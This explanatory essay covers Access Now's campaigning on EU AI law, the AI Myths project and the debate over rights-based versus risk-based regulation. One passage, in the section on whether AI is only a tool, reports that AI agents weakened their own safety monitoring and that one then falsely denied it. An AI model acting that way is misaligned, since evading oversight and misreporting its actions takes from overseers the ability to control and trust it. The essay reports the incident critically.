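# Daniel Leufer, Fanny Hidvégi and Access Now's work on AI policy

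## Who are Leufer and Hidvégi, and why did they want law instead of ethics guidelines?

Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvégi are digital rights advocates who worked together in Brussels for Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights in the digital world. There they worked on the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that governs how companies and public bodies may sell and use artificial intelligence in the EU. Since 2019 they have argued that governments should regulate AI through enforceable law that starts from people's rights and bans some uses outright.

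Four people founded Access Now in response to Iran's contested 2009 election, according to *Member in the Spotlight*, a profile by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), of which Access Now is a member. They helped protesters communicate securely, protected independent websites and spread video footage that the government was trying to keep in the country. Access Now still runs a 24-hour digital security helpline for activists and journalists, and it hosts RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. Arzu Geybulla and Alejandro Mayoral Baños have been its co-executive directors since January 2026, according to Access Now's *Strengthening the foundation*. Leufer said in *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot recorded in February 2024, that the Brussels office mainly follows EU regulation.

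### The people

Hidvégi studied law in Budapest. For three years she ran the freedom of information and data protection programme of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, where she went to court alongside journalists and opposed Hungary's data retention law. Access Now's *Fanny Hidvegi (Archived Bio)* also lists a Washington fellowship on EU-US data transfers and work as a consumer protection lawyer. She then spent more than seven years at Access Now, where she led European policy. In April 2024 she became policy director of the AI Collaborative, an Omidyar Group initiative, according to the author notes in Leufer and Hidvégi's *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. She also chairs the board of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union.

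Leufer trained in philosophy and has a doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium. He was already writing with Hidvégi in April 2019, before he had a post at Access Now. The organisation hosted him as a Mozilla Fellow from October 2019 to July 2020, and he then joined the staff, as he recounts in Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*. During the fellowship he built AI Myths, a website about misconceptions of AI. He still works at the Brussels office, where he leads policy on emerging technologies. He also sits on an OECD expert group on the future of AI, according to Access Now's *Daniel Leufer*.

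Their colleague Estelle Massé led Access Now's work on data protection and sat on the European Commission's expert group on applying the GDPR, according to Access Now's *Estelle Massé (Archived Bio)*. She has since joined the Commission's justice department as a policy officer, according to a conference profile, *Estelle Massé*. Another colleague, Caterina Rodelli, works on borders and migration. Before joining Access Now, she advised on lawsuits against EU migration policy in the Mediterranean and Libya. Access Now's *Caterina Rodelli* includes research from March 2026 on the companies behind the EU's border surveillance. She also helps steer #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition on technology and migration, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*.

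### Two laws and a short chronology

Leufer and Hidvégi use the GDPR as their example of a rights-based law. It has applied since May 2018 and gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see what an organisation holds about them, to correct it and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Every organisation that handles personal data has matching duties, which national authorities enforce with fines.

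The AI Act sorts uses of AI by estimated risk instead, and the duties depend on the tier.

| Tier | What the law requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| High-risk | Providers and users must meet set duties, such as risk management and human oversight | Scoring exams; sorting job applications; credit scoring |
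| Transparency-only | People must know that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots |
| Unregulated | No new duties, though other laws still apply | Spam filters |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine prohibited practices and places most AI systems at limited or no risk. The law reached this form in stages:

- **April 2019.** The High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission had appointed the year before, publishes voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
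- **February 2020.** The Commission sets out its plans in a White Paper. As the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission sets out data strategy & AI white paper* summarises it, high-risk systems would face rules and the rest could carry a voluntary label.
- **April 2021.** The Commission proposes the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each draw up their own version.
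- **December 2023.** Parliament and Council reach a deal, and the Act becomes law in 2024.
- **February 2025.** The first eight bans take effect.
- **July 2026.** The AI Omnibus amends the Act. It adds a ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material, from December 2026.

The duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, as Swan (2026), in *Accessibility and the EU AI Act*, points out.

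### On the High-Level Expert Group

Access Now was already arguing from human rights law before the guidelines existed. With Amnesty International, it led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration of May 2018, which applies the right to equality and non-discrimination to machine learning. Like an ethics code, the declaration isn't binding, but the rights it invoked were already law, and its drafters wanted governments and companies to act on that. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* describes a wider debate still framed mainly as ethical guidance. In a report that November, Access Now complained that European governments had done "surprisingly little" to apply existing anti-discrimination law to AI. It also worried about national strategies that gave "a nod to 'ethics'", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report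 recommends AI-specific human rights framework*.

Hidvégi brought these views to a panel of 52. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, and 26 from industry when they included lobby associations. The panel also had four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Access Now complained of a business majority, though 26 is exactly half. Industry did outnumber the consumer and rights groups by more than two to one.

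In its voluntary guidelines, the panel defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It named four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and included a list of questions developers could use to assess their own systems.

Access Now supported the result, with conditions. In *AI ethics guidance a first step* (2019), a joint press release with the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, Hidvégi said that trustworthy AI would help "only if the guidelines are matched by the development and enforcement of adequate safeguards". She and Leufer explained their reasons at more length in Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*. They liked that the panel had drawn its principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because legislators could more easily turn such principles into binding rules.

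Hidvégi and Leufer objected mainly to how the panel treated the word "lawful". The panel told developers to obey existing law, observed that law often lags behind technology, and left ethics to fill the gap. Hidvégi and Leufer wanted human rights to fill it. They argued that a company can write off a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights "command respect and adherence in all circumstances". They also thought the panel had ignored the advertising business model behind many technology scandals, in which the incentives that make the algorithms profitable also invite abuse. The panel had insisted that its assessment list was not a set of boxes to tick. They replied that developers should tick the boxes for law and human rights before moving on to open reflection, and that the urgent job was to define those boxes. So they asked the Commission to map the laws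 that already apply to AI, update those on safety, liability, consumers and data, check whether anyone enforces them, make human rights impact assessments enforceable, and set red lines.

On the panel, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to define the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report that the pair held workshops and listed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed for the removal of the term "red lines", and it was removed along with the word "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of BEUC named the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope as a driving force; the lobbyist declined to comment. Metzinger (2019) told an audience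 at the European Parliament on 19 March, three weeks before the guidelines were published, that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry dominated the text.

Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for companies cultivating a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent law. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his view that universities were also involved, because technology firms paid for research that gave an illusion of action. Häggström supported him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), but he was hardly neutral, having worked with Metzinger on draft passages that the panel left out.

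The charge is somewhat overstated, since industry was not behind every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control, was cut after two academics on the panel, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it. Metzinger, in the op-ed extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. The evidence for delay is stronger. The panel's second task was to advise on regulation, and Klöver and Fanta report that it suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of finishing the ethics text late.

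### Are guidelines really useless?

Leufer made the general case against relying on ethics guidelines most fully in the AI Myths essay *Ethics guidelines will save us*. By 2019 researchers had found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Leufer thinks agreement came easily because the terms are vague. There are 21 definitions of fairness in machine learning, and some are incompatible, so two companies can both keep a promise of fairness and still work against each other. If the promise had serious legal consequences, they would argue far more about what it meant.

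Nobody enforces the promise either. Leufer doesn't object to companies employing ethicists, who may well improve a product. But an employee is in a poor position to tell an employer that the product should not exist, as Leufer believes of Clearview AI's facial recognition tool. Google's first AI principle allowed projects whose likely benefits substantially exceeded their foreseeable risks, and Leufer asks who would benefit and who would bear the risks. Human rights law, as he presents it, begins from the idea that some harms are unacceptable whatever anyone else gains. It also has institutions that settle disputes over what the law means and can enforce their decisions.

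He is more careful than Metzinger about motive. He suggests fear of regulation as one possible reason for the boom in guidelines, but admits that the cause is hard to establish. His argument doesn't depend on that explanation, because even a company with the best intentions can leave a person wronged by its system with nowhere to complain.

The contrast with human rights is overstated in one respect. Governments may limit most Charter rights, including privacy, where the limit is necessary and proportionate, so few of these rights hold "in all circumstances". Rights therefore need weighing too, but by a court that must give reasons rather than by the company that wants to sell the product. The Charter also primarily binds EU institutions and member states and applies to companies mostly through other laws, which is itself a reason to legislate.

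*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) later made a similar case more harshly. It argues that AI principles are meaningless because people contest them, isolated because the industry largely ignores ethics, and toothless because breaching them has no consequences. Defenders of guidelines have answers to Munn that also apply to Leufer. They reply that a broad principle can be the honest choice, because developers cannot satisfy every sensible measure of fairness at once when a trait is more common in one group than in another and no system predicts it perfectly. A good guideline requires developers to pick one measure, apply it and tell people which they picked, and some guidelines contain more than 70 requirements at that level of detail. Defenders also reply that others can give guidelines force. Manufacturers put the CE mark on their own products to declare that they meet EU standards,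 and AI guidelines could work the same way or develop into technical standards that legislators then build on.

The answer on vagueness is good and takes much of the force out of Leufer's fairness example, but the answer on enforcement concedes most of his point. The CE mark works because product law backs it and authorities can punish its false use, whereas there is no legal demand to be ethical, as O'Hara (2026) observes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*. It is still disputed whether guidelines prepare the way for law or substitute for it.

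In the EU, ethics guidelines ended up preparing the way for law, though that outcome was uncertain for a while. In October 2020, 14 member states led by Denmark urged the Commission to avoid burdensome requirements and favoured soft law, such as codes and labels without legal force. In *Attention EU regulators*, a joint analysis by EDRi and Access Now, Chander and Jakubowska attacked that position and a European Parliament report on AI ethics that drew no red lines. In April 2021, the Commission proposed binding law. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (2026), EU officials now defend the AI Act by pointing out that companies must assess and reduce risks or face massive fines and even bans.

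### Joining and leaving the Partnership on AI

On 15 May 2019, five weeks after the guidelines came out, Access Now joined another voluntary venture, the Partnership on AI, which technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had set up in 2016 to agree on good practice. In its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Access Now repeated its reservation that ethics as a policy tool is "not sufficient" without binding safeguards. It still hoped to influence companies from the inside.

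Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. Its resignation letter said that civil society had an ever smaller role in the partnership, and that it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members disagreed so widely that the partnership's publications were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". Sandboxing lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with looser rules.

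This is one member's account of its own departure, but it complicates Access Now's earlier complaint that the expert group had too many industry seats. More than half of the partnership's 100-odd members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, yet by Access Now's account the companies still did not change their positions. A better balance of seats would probably not have been enough in Brussels either if the outcome was not binding.

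A later example came in February 2025, when Google revised its AI principles and dropped commitments against weapons and surveillance. Access Now took this as proof that binding rules were needed. The narrow point is hard to dispute, since Google had made the commitments on its own and could withdraw them without anyone else's agreement.

### How they press their case

Expert groups remained one of several ways to take part in policymaking. Hidvégi also served on a Council of Europe committee on freedom of expression. Her documented role in the European Parliament is a seat on the international board that advises its science and technology panel, not testimony at a hearing. Access Now responds in writing to the Commission's public consultations. Its response to the 2020 White Paper made six recommendations, including a ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights. It also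 sometimes submits expert opinions in court cases. In June 2020 it did so in a Brazilian consumer group's case against a São Paulo metro operator, whose cameras fed software that supposedly detected passengers' emotions, age and gender. Staff speak at international meetings too. The policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena spoke at a United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and a text was published as Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026).

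Access Now relies mostly on joint letters. Leufer recalls that the draft AI Act touched so many fields, from policing to disability, that each campaign group risked lobbying only on its own issue. Access Now and EDRi put together a coalition, which published a statement from 115 organisations in November 2021. Statewatch's *EU* lists Access Now among the statement's ten drafters. Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights* quotes Hidvégi as saying at the time that her priority was a law that protects people's rights, rather than an EU law on AI as such. Access Now has continued to use joint letters since she left. In June 2026 it joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other signatories in calling for a halt to AI in military targeting.

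Another reason to work in coalitions was the size of Access Now's team. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, given during negotiations on the Act, Hidvégi described her team as very small compared with the number of people companies, governments and EU institutions had working on the same files. She rated the joint work with other organisations as the biggest win up to then, ahead of anything in the text of the law.

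## What did the AI Myths project argue, and how has it held up?

Leufer's essay on ethics guidelines is one of eight on the AI Myths site. The idea for the site came from a session at RightsCon in Tunis in 2019, where people from civil society, governments, international institutions and companies discussed how to coordinate their work on AI and human rights. Leufer writes on Access Now's blog that they all complained of spending a huge amount of time refuting misconceptions. They drew up a list of the worst ones, and Leufer, who was applying for a fellowship from Mozilla and the Ford Foundation, made the list his project.

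He then sent out a survey that let people rank the myths and add their own. His call for answers, published by the Mozilla Foundation, asked which were "most harmful in the here and now". After further consultations he settled on eight, and he launched the site on 29 July 2020, during the online RightsCon. In AI Myths' *The project*, Leufer thanks Hidvégi for inspiring the work and guiding it throughout. Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, students at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, wrote most of the essay on regulation. The team also included software developer and artist Alexa Steinbrück and graphic designer Zuzana Liptakova. After the launch, Leufer published an opinion piece about the site in the journal *Patterns*, according to AI Myths' *News*.

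| Myth | The site's answer |
|---|---|
| AI has agency | People use machine learning as a tool, and a headline that leaves them out also hides who is responsible |
| Superintelligence is coming soon | Researchers have built only narrow systems and are not close to a general one |
| The term AI has a clear meaning | The term covers everything from pizza-making robots to imagined machine overlords, so name the technique instead |
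| AI can solve any problem | More data helps with recognising faces but hardly at all with predicting how people's lives will go |
| AI can be objective or unbiased | It can't, and work on removing bias can distract from questions of power |
| Ethics guidelines will save us | Companies can break voluntary principles without consequence |
| We can't regulate AI | Governments have regulated new technologies before, and innovation survived |
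| AI means shiny humanoid robots | Most articles illustrated with robots are about software, and many of the robots are sexualised |

The list shows what campaigners and officials were tired of hearing in 2019, but it doesn't measure what the public believed. Leufer warned readers that none of the eight myths has a simple refutation.

### Putting people back into the headline

The essay on agency comes with a small program that rewrites real headlines. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, a post announcing the launch, gives the example "Would AI be better at governing than politicians??" The program replaces "AI" with "unelected people who hide behind a smokescreen of technology" and "politicians" with "people who were democratically elected". The headline then compares two groups of people instead of software and politicians, which makes it obvious that voters chose only one of the groups.

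The rewrite makes its point, but it's loaded, because nothing in the original headline suggests that anyone is hiding. Leufer gave a fairer example in his call for survey answers. He suggested that journalists write that a team of researchers had used machine learning to help speed up the discovery of a drug, instead of writing that an AI system had discovered it. He thought the usual wording exaggerated what the technology could do, blurred responsibility when something went wrong, and hid the human labour behind the system.

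### Naming the technique

Leufer took a similar approach in AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*. His main example was Predictim, which claimed to screen babysitters with advanced artificial intelligence. It scanned candidates' social media and scored them for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and "attitude". Leufer rewrote the sales pitch in plainer terms. Predictim used language software that could not recognise irony, and such tools consistently flagged posts by African Americans as inappropriate. It also used image recognition, a technology that had led a British police system to mistake sand dunes for nudity. A parent who read that description would probably not have used the service. The company closed after public criticism.

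Leufer recommended replacing "AI" with the name of the technique, and built a tool that lets readers try it. The advice suited 2020, when most systems did one job and the name of the technique gave some idea of its limits. It is less useful now, because "natural language processing" could describe both a system that scores babysitters and a model that writes software. Readers learn more from an account of what a system decides, about whom, and how often it is wrong, which Leufer's rewritten pitch also included.

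### Problems that more data doesn't solve

*AI can solve any problem* has lasted better than most of the AI Myths site. Leufer took its structure from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who sorts the uses of machine learning into three groups. Perception problems, such as transcribing speech or matching two photographs of a face, have a right answer, and more data and computing power bring a system closer to it. In problems of judgement, such as filtering spam, a system learns from examples that people have labelled, so it does well only where people agree on the labels. The third group is predicting social outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime or do well in a job, where people disagree about the categories and the events have not happened yet.

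Two studies supported Leufer's doubts about social prediction. In the Fragile Families challenge, researchers tried to predict six outcomes in families' lives from nearly 13,000 data points on each of more than 4,000 families. No entry was reasonably accurate, and the best barely beat a century-old statistical method that used four data points. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that it was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as the software, which used 137 features.

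Both studies tested methods from before 2020, but the difficulty they found lies partly in the data, because a better model can't recover facts about a family's future that nobody has recorded. Narayanan and Kapoor kept the distinction in *AI Snake Oil*, after chatbots arrived, calling the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable" and predictive AI "a different story".

The essay is weaker where it predicts what machine learning will never do. Leufer wrote that translation tools would "never produce award-winning translations of literature", but gave no argument for "never". He did argue that nobody can train a system to judge whether literature is good, because there is no set of examples that everyone would accept. No advance in AI would resolve that objection, but it applies equally to human critics.

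He also argued that a facial recognition system could violate people's rights even if it made no mistakes, so this part of his case against AI never depended on the technology working badly. In AI Myths' *AI can be objective/unbiased*, he warned that attempts to fix bias can draw attention away from whether a system is legitimate.

### Can governments regulate what they don't understand?

In AI Myths' *We can't regulate AI*, Jang answered the complaint that politicians know too little about AI to make laws for it. When the US Congress required railway fares to be "reasonable and just" in 1887, its members were regulating the effect on passengers and didn't need to understand steam engines. Legislators can likewise regulate live facial recognition by considering what it does to people in a public square, leaving the algorithms aside.

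Mueller argued against the claim that regulation kills innovation. Car makers resisted seat belts but were not ruined when belts became standard. After the GDPR took effect, the Dutch advertising agency Ster stopped targeting individuals and matched advertisements to page content instead, and its profits rose. Her examples refute the claim that regulation always kills innovation, but because she chose cases that had turned out well, they can't show how much a particular AI law would hold back innovation.

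Jang's approach works best when legislators can foresee the use. A railway carries passengers and goods, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses that its developer never planned. In addition, some of the incidents AI companies reported in 2026 happened during testing, so a law that covers only how customers use a product would not have applied to them.

### Superintelligence, claim by claim

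Leufer began AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* by pointing out that a pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic. "Superintelligence" is therefore only a meaningful term if it refers to outperforming people across many general areas of thought, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it. Leufer defined general AI as a machine that could do, or learn to do, any task a human can. He wrote that only narrow AI existed, that such systems were typically useless outside their one task, and that nobody was close to building anything general.

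This was a fair description of most AI in July 2020, but a few weeks earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, a single model that could translate, answer questions and write simple code. The site's reading list mentions GPT-3 only through an article about the limits of language models.

The description no longer fits today's leading models, which write software, analyse documents and do research mathematics. They still can't do everything a person can, so they fall short of general AI by Leufer's demanding definition, but they are clearly useful for more than one task. Leufer also dismissed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 because he thought it rested on flawed ideas about intelligence. That date now looks much less far-fetched than it did.

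Many experts still shared Leufer's doubts years later. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce general AI. The respondents were judging only that route, however, whereas Leufer had written that general AI was not close by any route.

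Progress in AI hasn't weakened Leufer's point about the Turing test. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the person takes it for the human. Kurzweil treated a pass as proof of human-level intelligence. Leufer replied that a pass would more likely show that engineers had built a system that was good at deceiving testers. He was right about what the test measures. The argument matters less now, though, because there is direct evidence of what models can do, so nobody needs to infer it from a conversation.

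For the rest of his case Leufer relied on François Chollet, a machine learning researcher who had argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is implausible. Chollet thought that all intelligence is specialised, and that a superhuman brain in our world would achieve little more than a clever person does. He reasoned that otherwise people with exceptionally high IQs would already "solve major outstanding problems", and they don't. The comparison is weak because a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes might think far faster than any person or combine a great many minds, neither of which someone with a high IQ can do.

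Chollet's argument about friction is harder to dismiss. He held that the world slows down whatever intelligence produces; in his words, "Exponential progress, meet exponential friction." Leufer's examples were inequality and the climate crisis, which persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Leufer concluded that AI would bring huge improvements, but gradually. Mathematics has very little friction of this kind, because a proof needs no permits and faces no political opposition, and a computer can check every line.

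Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend an updated version of the friction argument. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine when its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can verify the answer and open-ended ones. Narayanan, whose earlier work supplied the structure for Leufer's essay on unsolvable problems, now defends the friction argument but not the claim that AI is narrow.

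Chollet himself later reported a sudden improvement on ARC, a set of visual puzzles he designed to test whether a system can adapt to tasks it has never met. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), he wrote that OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, up from GPT-4o's 5% earlier that year. He called this a step-function increase in capability, though he didn't think o3 was general AI. The result is hard to reconcile with Leufer's forecast that AI would improve "gradually", though a leap on one test is not an intelligence explosion. Leufer never said how fast gradual progress would be, so his forecast is difficult to prove wrong and not very informative.

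Leufer conceded that speculation about superintelligence "cannot be definitively refuted", because "unprecedented technological leaps" might surprise the sceptics. He then joked that nobody could rule out an alien superintelligence on its way to destroy us either. He was right to make the concession, but the joke wrongly put a foreseeable development in the same class as an absurd one.

### Is AI still only a tool?

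In the essay on agency, Leufer wrote that people use machine learning to do things, and he could assume that someone had chosen what the system did. That assumption is harder to make about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

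That headline is a good candidate for Leufer's program. A rewrite might read, "OpenAI gave its software enough access to switch off the monitoring meant to supervise it." This version is accurate and restores the company's role, but it omits the most alarming fact, which is that nobody at OpenAI had asked the software to do that.

Other writers still defend the view that AI is a tool. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) calls it a human-directed tool that society must govern. Margaryan (2025) argues in an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute that talk of machine agency transfers power to the people who design and control the machines. An article from Brookings points out that responsibility looks vaguer when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed the system.

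These writers are right about responsibility, but they don't need the claim about tools to support that view. The law already holds employers liable for much of what their staff do, and owners for their dogs, even though staff and dogs sometimes act on their own. A company that releases an agent can be held responsible for it in the same way, even if no employee chose the harmful step. Leufer's demand for accountability therefore still holds, but his description of the technology needs changing. Journalists should name the company and report any actions its software took without instruction.

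### Does myth-busting work?

In *Myth-busting AI won't work*, published on ZDNet three days after the launch, the technology journalist Tiernan Ray (2020) called the site well-intentioned but "bound to fail" because most people have no idea how AI works. He argued that people who understand the technology see at once that the myths are silly, while everyone else has nothing to replace them with and will go back to them. Ray blamed journalists who never explain the science, companies that make their products look more sophisticated than they are, and scholars who rarely address the public. He thought they had all neglected to explain the computer, the machine on which every algorithm runs.

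Ray also thought that Leufer had cause and effect the wrong way round. According to the AI Myths home page, misunderstandings help to make AI opaque, but Ray thought people misunderstand AI because it was opaque to them in the first place.

Leufer's position was less one-sided than that. In his call for survey answers, he had named other sources of opacity, including neural networks that nobody can fully interpret and companies that invoke trade secrets. Several of the essays also explain some of the science Ray wanted, such as how a system learns from labelled pictures to tell cats from croissants. The site was written largely for campaigners and policymakers, who needed answers to arguments they kept meeting in their work. Ray's objection is stronger for the general public, whom Leufer also hoped to reach. Neither offered evidence about whether such essays change anyone's mind.

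Leufer called the AI Myths site a live resource that he would update, but the latest news item on its home page dates from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. The research institute Data & Society took up similar work in August 2025, when it began *Myths of AI*, a series of policy briefs to counter claims that AI will bring prosperity and climate breakthroughs.

### From hype to security

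Leufer has since applied his scepticism to AI's critics as well as its promoters. In July 2024, with elections due in many countries, Access Now published his *Generative AI and election disinformation: much ado about nothing?* Many commentators were warning that generated text and images would make disinformation much worse, and Leufer asked whether this would be the disaster for democracy they feared. The question was useful for a campaigner to raise because exaggerated fears, like exaggerated promises, can make a product seem more powerful than it is.

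His work on generative AI in 2026 focuses more on security. In February Access Now ran *Artificial Insecurity*, a series of three posts on the "dodgy digital security practices underlying advanced AI tools". Each post covers one of the three traditional aims of information security. The post on confidentiality discusses how language models can expose people's data, the one on integrity discusses the threat they pose to reliable information, and the one on availability discusses how their spread affects whether systems stay accessible. Leaks matter to Access Now because its helpline serves activists and journalists, and a leaked conversation can put them in danger.

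Unlike much of the superintelligence essay, these concerns don't depend on AI being weak. If anything, they grow as the technology improves, because people give a capable assistant access to their email, files and accounts, and a security failure then exposes all of them.

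## Should AI law start from rights or from risks, and what did the EU choose?

In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé objected to its risk-based approach in Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. Under that approach, which the Commission had announced in its White Paper, a system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health care, and its particular use carried significant risks. Hiring software and remote biometric identification might count in any sector.

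They first argued that risk assessment works well when a company estimates dangers to its own operations, because the company bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Under the Commission's plan, a company would instead weigh its operational risks against other people's rights, and because it would want to sell the product, it would gain by rating the risk low.

A system wrongly rated as low-risk would then escape oversight, so the mistake would be hard to discover. The authors expected such mistakes because AI systems can behave unpredictably and because some harmful uses look trivial. Their example was software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Companies use it widely and few people worry about it, yet it systematically misgenders trans people. The authors also thought that some uses, such as remote biometric identification, would be unacceptable with any safeguard, and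 that talk of "risk" would encourage legislators to look for safeguards when they should ban these uses.

As an alternative, they proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every AI system, in every sector, public or private. Anyone who wanted to develop or use a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. Independent experts and regulators would carry out assessments before release and regularly afterwards. Risk would be considered only after an assessment, when deciding how to act on the result.

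The point about incentives is sound, but it also applies to the alternative, because a developer that assesses its own product has the same reason to find no violation. The proposal therefore depends on the independent experts, and there could hardly be enough of them to examine every spam filter. By August 2021, Access Now had narrowed its demand to impact assessments for high-risk systems only.

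### Is the GDPR a rights-based law?

Supporters of the Commission's plan cited the GDPR as a precedent for regulating by risk. Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé saw it as a precedent for regulating by rights, quoting a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people's rights apply "regardless of the level of the risks". In the same statement, however, the authorities accepted the use of risk as part of "a scalable and proportionate approach to compliance".

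The GDPR combines rights with risk-based duties. Anyone can ask a corner shop or an advertising giant for a copy of their data, and neither can refuse just because the risk is low. But an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment only when its use of data is likely to create a high risk, and it must tell people about a data breach only when the breach meets the same threshold. Duties like these make it reasonable to place the GDPR among the EU's risk-based laws, as *The European risk-based approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) does.

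*Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further and argues that rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Conversely, Vargas and De Gregorio find that EU risk regulation increasingly rests on values such as fundamental rights and democracy rather than scientific evidence.

The labels therefore distinguish the two laws poorly, but the laws still differ for someone affected by a low-risk system. That person keeps their GDPR rights but gets little from the AI Act, other than notice in some cases that they are dealing with AI.

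In a May 2024 *UCLA Law Review Discourse* article written with Alessia Zornetta, a doctoral candidate at UCLA, Leufer and Hidvegi argued that moving away from the GDPR's approach undermines the AI Act's ability to protect human rights. They also warned that the risk-based approach was likely to spread, because other countries often copy EU law. Their one comfort was that the Act will "coexist with the GDPR" and the Charter, a passage Tafani (2024) quotes in *GDPR could protect us from the AI Act*.

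Tafani adds that a right can be violated without any harm, so an assessment that looks only for harm will miss some violations even if the company conducts it honestly. Someone who secretly reads another person's letters violates their privacy even if nothing bad comes of it. The AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a company may manipulate people in ways it considers good for them.

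### Can rights be non-negotiable?

The 2021 post calls rights "non-negotiable" and rejects any balancing of them against companies' interests. This goes too far, as does the earlier claim that rights hold "in all circumstances", because the Charter allows proportionate limits on most rights. Under Article 52(1), a limit must also have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and serve a general interest or the rights of others. Companies can invoke the Charter too, since Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business.

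Even when EU legislators banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, they had to justify limiting freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they defend the ban as proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows for consent.

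"Non-negotiable" accurately describes a few absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, and the essence of other rights. Beyond that, the only part of Access Now's argument that holds up is its objection to letting companies weigh rights against other interests in private.

By contrast, Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act is not risk-based enough. He objects that it lacks a proper analysis of risks against benefits, relies little on empirical evidence and fixes closed categories in advance. An earlier version of the paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, though Ebers describes the research as independent. His objection to closed categories overlaps with Access Now's. A fixed list can miss a dangerous system that nobody thought to include, or impose heavy duties on a harmless one because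 its field is listed.

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit trace the Act's problems to its mixture of product safety law and fundamental rights, and think it may deliver too little of both. The two fit together awkwardly because a manufacturer can test a toaster for safety before selling it, but an AI system's effect on people's rights depends heavily on who uses it and on whom.

### What Access Now asked for and what it got

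Access Now centred its demands on that last point once there was a draft to amend. Its *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal a "workable framework" that needed significant changes. Access Now had stopped arguing against the risk tiers and was trying to improve them.

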